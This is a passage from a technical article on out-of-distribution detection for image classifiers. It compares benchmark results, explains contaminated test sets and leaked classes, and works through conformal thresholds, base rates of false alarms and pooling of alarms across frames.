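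Changing the unfamiliar images can also change which method does best. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure gave the best near-OOD result, at 88.3%, but it scored 81.4% on far-OOD images, where several methods that used no outliers did better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training outliers, which resembled one of the near-OOD collections but looked nothing like the digits and textures in the far-OOD group.

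Two careful studies can disagree widely about the same detector, as they did about GRAM. It came second of 21 detectors in Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 56 ResNet-50 networks. In Zhang and colleagues' results for an ordinary ResNet-50, it came fourth from last among 19 post-hoc methods on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The two teams used different test images and tuned the detectors differently, and their implementations may also differ. An engineer who had read only one of these studies could easily misjudge how well GRAM would work on their own classifier.

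### A test on plankton

Most benchmarks use photographs of everyday things. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, tested 22 detectors on underwater images from Daya Bay in southern China. Some of the species matter to people on shore because swarms of jellyfish can block a nuclear power plant's water outlets.

Han and colleagues divided 92 categories into 54 familiar ones, 26 near-OOD ones and 12 far-OOD ones. The near-OOD images show less common plankton and larval stages, and the far-OOD images show bubbles, body fragments and other particles. All 92 categories come from the same collection. Earlier plankton studies had often taken unfamiliar images from collections with different imaging conditions, where a detector could succeed by responding to the change of camera. Han and colleagues also added seven ordinary image collections,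 such as house numbers and textures, as a further far-OOD group.

In the plankton study, ViM, which combines the logits with a feature residual, was clearly the best method, particularly on far-OOD images. In Shin and Kim's comparison on ImageNet, ViM also scored well on far-OOD images with ResNet-50 (92.6%), but its near-OOD score of 72.0% was lower than that of the plain softmax probability. The plankton result is therefore good evidence for trying ViM on similar images, but weaker evidence for using it on other subjects.

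Han and colleagues' results also favour erratic detectors, because they trained several kinds of network and report each detector only on the one where it did best. Applying the same rule to the near-OOD columns of the table above ranks the detectors, from best to worst, as Mahalanobis, ASH, softmax, energy, nearest neighbours. Averaging over the three networks ranks them as softmax, nearest neighbours, energy, Mahalanobis, ASH. ASH falls from second place to last because its average is only 59%. A user who already has a classifier can't choose the network that best suits a detector.

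### Familiar images in the unfamiliar pile

A collection of "unfamiliar" images may contain familiar ones. For example, a photograph labelled as a meadow may also show a cow, when "cow" is a known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein assembled NINCO in 2023 because such images were common in the collections then used with ImageNet. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that they found objects from known classes in more than half of the images in some of those collections.

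Images of known classes in a supposedly unfamiliar collection make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose they make up half of the collection, and a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar content perfectly. It correctly ranks every pair that includes a truly unfamiliar image and about half of the other pairs, so its AUROC is about 75%. Its FPR95 is at least 47.5%, because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled half and these count as errors. A worse detector that reacts to an irrelevant difference between the collections, such as image quality, could get a higher score.

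Irrelevant differences can also make a test too easy. Zhang and colleagues excluded two image collections used in the original ODIN experiments because the images contained obvious artefacts. One was the set of TinyImageNet photographs on which ODIN had nearly halved the FPR95 of a CIFAR-100 network. Some of that improvement may therefore be due to how the photographs were resized.

### A known class in the role of a novel one

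Balachandran found the opposite mistake while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector measures how an image's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. With memos as the unfamiliar class, its AUROC was 32.6%, meaning it tended to score memos as more familiar than the familiar documents. Those scores were correct, because the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data also contained them.

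When Balachandran retrained the network without the memos, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. It was 93.6% with the original network and advertisements, which that network had never seen, in place of the memos.

He proposes a check for this kind of leak that doesn't require retraining the network. The check compares the best ordinary detector with a simple linear classifier that gets labelled examples of both the known classes and the supposedly novel one. If the network was trained on the supposedly novel class, it has learned to separate that class from the others, so the linear classifier succeeds almost perfectly. The ordinary detectors do badly because they have stored the class as familiar. The check raises an alarm if the linear classifier's AUROC is close to 100% and no ordinary detector reaches 65%.

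On photographs where Balachandran already knew whether there was a leak, the check detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases. When he applied it to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections, it flagged only one, CIFAR-100 (familiar) with CIFAR-10 (unfamiliar). He found no leak in that pair and attributes the flag to the pair's difficulty. This result is reassuring about the standard benchmarks, although the 52 known cases weren't independent and the low threshold means that the check can mistake a hard novel class for a leaked one. The danger is greater when engineers make their own test by holding back a class. If they hold back the tram warning but forget to delete its images from the monitor's stored features, they will conclude that a working monitor has failed.

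### Settings chosen on the test outliers

ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector had an unfair advantage because their settings were chosen using images from the test collections. OpenOOD v1.5 greatly reduces that advantage by using separate validation images, though these still give a detector some examples of novel images. For ImageNet, the validation images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test collections. The validation images and that test collection contain different classes in the same style of photograph.

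A method's description does not always make clear how much the method relies on such examples. Denipitiyage and colleagues describe RankOOD as needing no auxiliary outliers, yet they fit the weights in its score to separate familiar from unfamiliar validation images. Shin and Kim calibrate PLUS on familiar images alone and use the same settings for every network, which is closer to what an engineer can do before seeing any novel images.

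### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar images

A monitor can perform well in all these tests and still miss many of the classifier's mistakes. Guérin and colleagues measured how many mistakes a perfect OOD detector would miss by simulating one that flags every OOD image and nothing else. They tested two networks on three familiar datasets, pairing each dataset with nine kinds of OOD data: three collections of novel classes, three distortions and three adversarial attacks.

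With novel classes, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, all of them on familiar images. With distortions and adversarial attacks, it missed even more. It also rejected many correct answers, because the network still recognised some of the altered images.

The 7% depends on the test containing many novel images. A classifier that is 93.7% accurate on familiar images makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them, and it gets every novel image wrong. If the test also includes 10,000 novel images, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of all errors. If only 100 images in 100,000 are novel, the classifier makes about 6,294 errors on familiar images, and the same detector catches 100 of 6,394 errors, or 1.6%.

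Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that their ranking also depended on whether the target was errors or OOD images. ReAct's clipping, for example, helped more clearly with errors. The researchers set most of the thresholds at the value that best balanced precision and recall. Finding that value requires labelled test data, so the monitors would probably do worse in use.

They also propose leaving out misclassified training images when building a box monitor meant to catch errors. A classifier usually gets a few of its own training images wrong (127 of 50,000 for one of their networks), and these often lie far from the rest of their class, so excluding them makes the boxes tighter. The share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, while precision stayed at about 68%.

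An earlier study by Ferreira and colleagues measured both how well monitors detect OOD data and how well they prevent errors. An alarm on a familiar sign that the classifier misread counted as a mistake on the first measure but a success on the second. The study tested three monitors on 79 datasets and concluded that they were no more accurate than one that raises alarms at random. Those were early monitors, and the result doesn't carry over to the newer detectors in the table, but it shows that a monitor can do well on some kinds of change, such as heavy snow, and still add little overall.

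### When no amount of familiar data is enough

More familiar images can't solve the problem in general. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any training procedure that sees only familiar images can be sure of approaching the best detector in a given family as the number of images grows. They proved that this is impossible under either of two sets of conditions:

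- Novel images can come from any distribution at all, including one that overlaps with the familiar images, and the family contains more than one way of dividing images into accepted and rejected.
- Familiar and novel images never overlap, but the family has limited complexity (technically, a finite VC dimension) and its detectors can accept an unlimited number of different inputs.

An example shows why a detector's limited complexity matters. Suppose familiar values lie between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5, in equal numbers, and the detector can accept only a single interval. If all the novel values are 6, the best interval runs from 1 to 5. If all the novel values are 3 and are as common as familiar ones, accepting only 1 to 2 is better, even though this rejects half of the familiar values. The training data is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine which interval is better.

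Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable in some more restricted settings, and noted that the conditions for impossibility may not hold in practice. *TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* lists a finite input space as a precondition both for detection and for catching errors. Digital images meet this condition, because a 32 × 32 colour picture can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different forms, but this is little help to an engineer with 50,000 training images. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't predict how well a detector will do on the novel images that a particular camera is likely to meet.

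### From a score to an alarm

A detector raises an alarm when an image's score crosses a chosen threshold. The usual way to choose it is to score familiar kinds of images that neither the classifier nor the detector used in training, then set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them. Using training images would make the threshold too strict, because a network tends to be unusually certain about images it was trained on.

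A conformal p-value does the same job and comes with an exact guarantee. For a new image x with OOD score S(x) and n held-out familiar images with scores S₁ to Sₙ,

p(x) = (1 + number of Sᵢ ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1).

In the earlier example, 20 familiar signs have scores from 1 to 20. A new sign with a score of 18.5 has two familiar scores above it, so its p-value is 3/21, or 0.14. A new sign with a score of 25 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A monitor that raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.05 flags only the second sign.

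If the new image is familiar and comes from the same source as the held-out images, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that p(x) is at most α is therefore at most α. This is true for any score and any distribution, so the clusters need not be Gaussian.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many novel images the monitor will catch, so even a detector that assigns scores at random meets it. A p-value of 0.03 also doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that the image is familiar.

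The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of held-out images, so the false-alarm rate with any one set may be higher than α. With 99 held-out images and α = 5%, the real rate will usually be between 1.7% and 10%. With 999 images, it will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. The guarantee also averages over the classes. A monitor could flag 1% of stop signs and 30% of some rare sign and still have an overall rate of 5%. Calculating p-values separately for each predicted class deals with this, but needs enough held-out images of each.

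If familiar images start to look different, for example because the lens gets dirty or winter comes, the held-out images no longer represent what the camera records for familiar classes, and the false-alarm rate can rise to any level. Consecutive frames are also a problem, because a thousand of them may show only 30 signs.

### When novel images are rare

Even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, most alarms may be false. Suppose a camera takes 100,000 pictures, of which 100 show novel signs. The monitor accepts 95% of the familiar signs. Its FPR95 is 50%, so it accepts half of the novel ones.

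| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,045 | 94,955 | 100,000 |

Only 50 of the 5,045 alarms, about 1%, are correct. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take 14 hours and find those 50 novel signs, but another 50 would still be among the accepted pictures.

In general, if π is the share of novel images, d the share of them that the monitor catches and α the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

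πd / [πd + (1 − π)α].

An alarm here raises the odds that a sign is novel by a factor of d/α = 10, from about one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. With the same monitor, 9% of alarms would be correct if 1% of the images were novel, and 53% if 10% were.

This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because they contain so many unfamiliar images. The ImageNet test with SSB-hard has 49,000 unfamiliar photographs and 45,000 familiar ones, so about 92% of this monitor's alarms would be right. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of unfamiliar images. *TRYGEN* recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when the two groups differ greatly in size. That measure reflects the share of alarms that are right, but only for the proportion in the test, so the test must have about the same proportion of unfamiliar images as the engineers expect in use.

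In some applications, most images are novel. Han and colleagues say that most images from an underwater camera are noise and that valuable plankton is rare. Most alarms there will be right, and the greater worry is that the monitor will discard the few plankton images worth keeping.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also catches fewer novel images. How many fewer depends on the shape of the score distributions. If the scores of familiar and novel images both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC determines the share of novel images caught at each false-alarm rate. The next table applies this assumption to the 100,000 pictures, with an AUROC of 80% for a good near-OOD result and 95% for a good far-OOD one.

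| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Novel images caught, AUROC 80% | Alarms that are right | Novel images caught, AUROC 95% | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4,995 | 32 of 100 | 0.6% | 75 of 100 | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 8 of 100 | 1.6% | 40 of 100 | 7% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 2 of 100 | 3% | 17 of 100 | 25% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because real scores don't follow normal distributions exactly, particularly at the extremes. But it suggests that at this base rate, a typical near-OOD detector can't produce trustworthy alarms at any threshold without missing almost every novel image. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% also requires at least 1,999 held-out images, because conformal p-values can't be that small with fewer.

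Whether a 1% success rate is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it makes a car slow down slightly, 5,000 unnecessary alarms may be tolerable. If it wakes an operator, the operator will soon stop paying attention. Some of the "false" alarms may be useful, because the classifier has often misread a familiar sign that gets a high score, at least when the score measures the classifier's confidence. An engineer who wants to catch errors should count those alarms as correct.

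### Pooling alarms over time

A camera usually sees the same sign in several frames, and combining them can make alarms much more reliable. Suppose the 100,000 pictures are now 100,000 signs, with three frames of each, and the monitor raises an alarm only if it flags all three. If mistakes in different frames were independent, a familiar sign would cause an alarm with a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so there would be about 12 false alarms instead of 4,995. The monitor would catch about 12 of the 100 novel signs, so about half of its alarms would be right.

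Mistakes in consecutive frames are rarely independent. If a branch hides half of a stop sign in one frame, it hides it in all three. In the worst case, the monitor gives the same result on every frame and pooling changes nothing. The actual benefit lies between that case and the benefit if mistakes were independent. Engineers can measure it only on recordings that follow each sign across frames, because unrelated photographs don't show how mistakes repeat. Pooling works best against brief disturbances, such as a reflection or one blurred frame.

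A fleet of cars can also pool its alarms by location. If a town puts up a new kind of sign, many cars will raise alarms at the same spot, while random false alarms will be scattered along the road. One person can then check that location instead of thousands of pictures. The check is still necessary because an overgrown stop sign would produce the same pattern.

Counting alarms is much less effective for finding rare novel classes. A monitor that flags 5% of familiar pictures and half of novel ones raises about 5,000 alarms in 100,000 familiar pictures, and about 5,045 if 100 of the pictures are novel. Chance alone changes the count by about 70 either way, even if the pictures are independent, so the extra 45 alarms would go unnoticed. If 1% of the pictures were novel, the count would rise by 450, well beyond chance. But if an engineer had set the threshold with 999 held-out images, they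 would know the false-alarm rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points, or 1,400 alarms, and might attribute the increase to that uncertainty. Comparing the count with the same monitor's count in earlier weeks avoids this problem, though a dirty lens or a change of season can also raise the count.

No form of pooling can detect a novel sign that the detector consistently classifies as familiar. If the network produces the same features for a novel 40 km/h sign as for a familiar 60 km/h sign, a thousand cars can drive past the novel sign without raising more alarms than they would at the 60 km/h sign.
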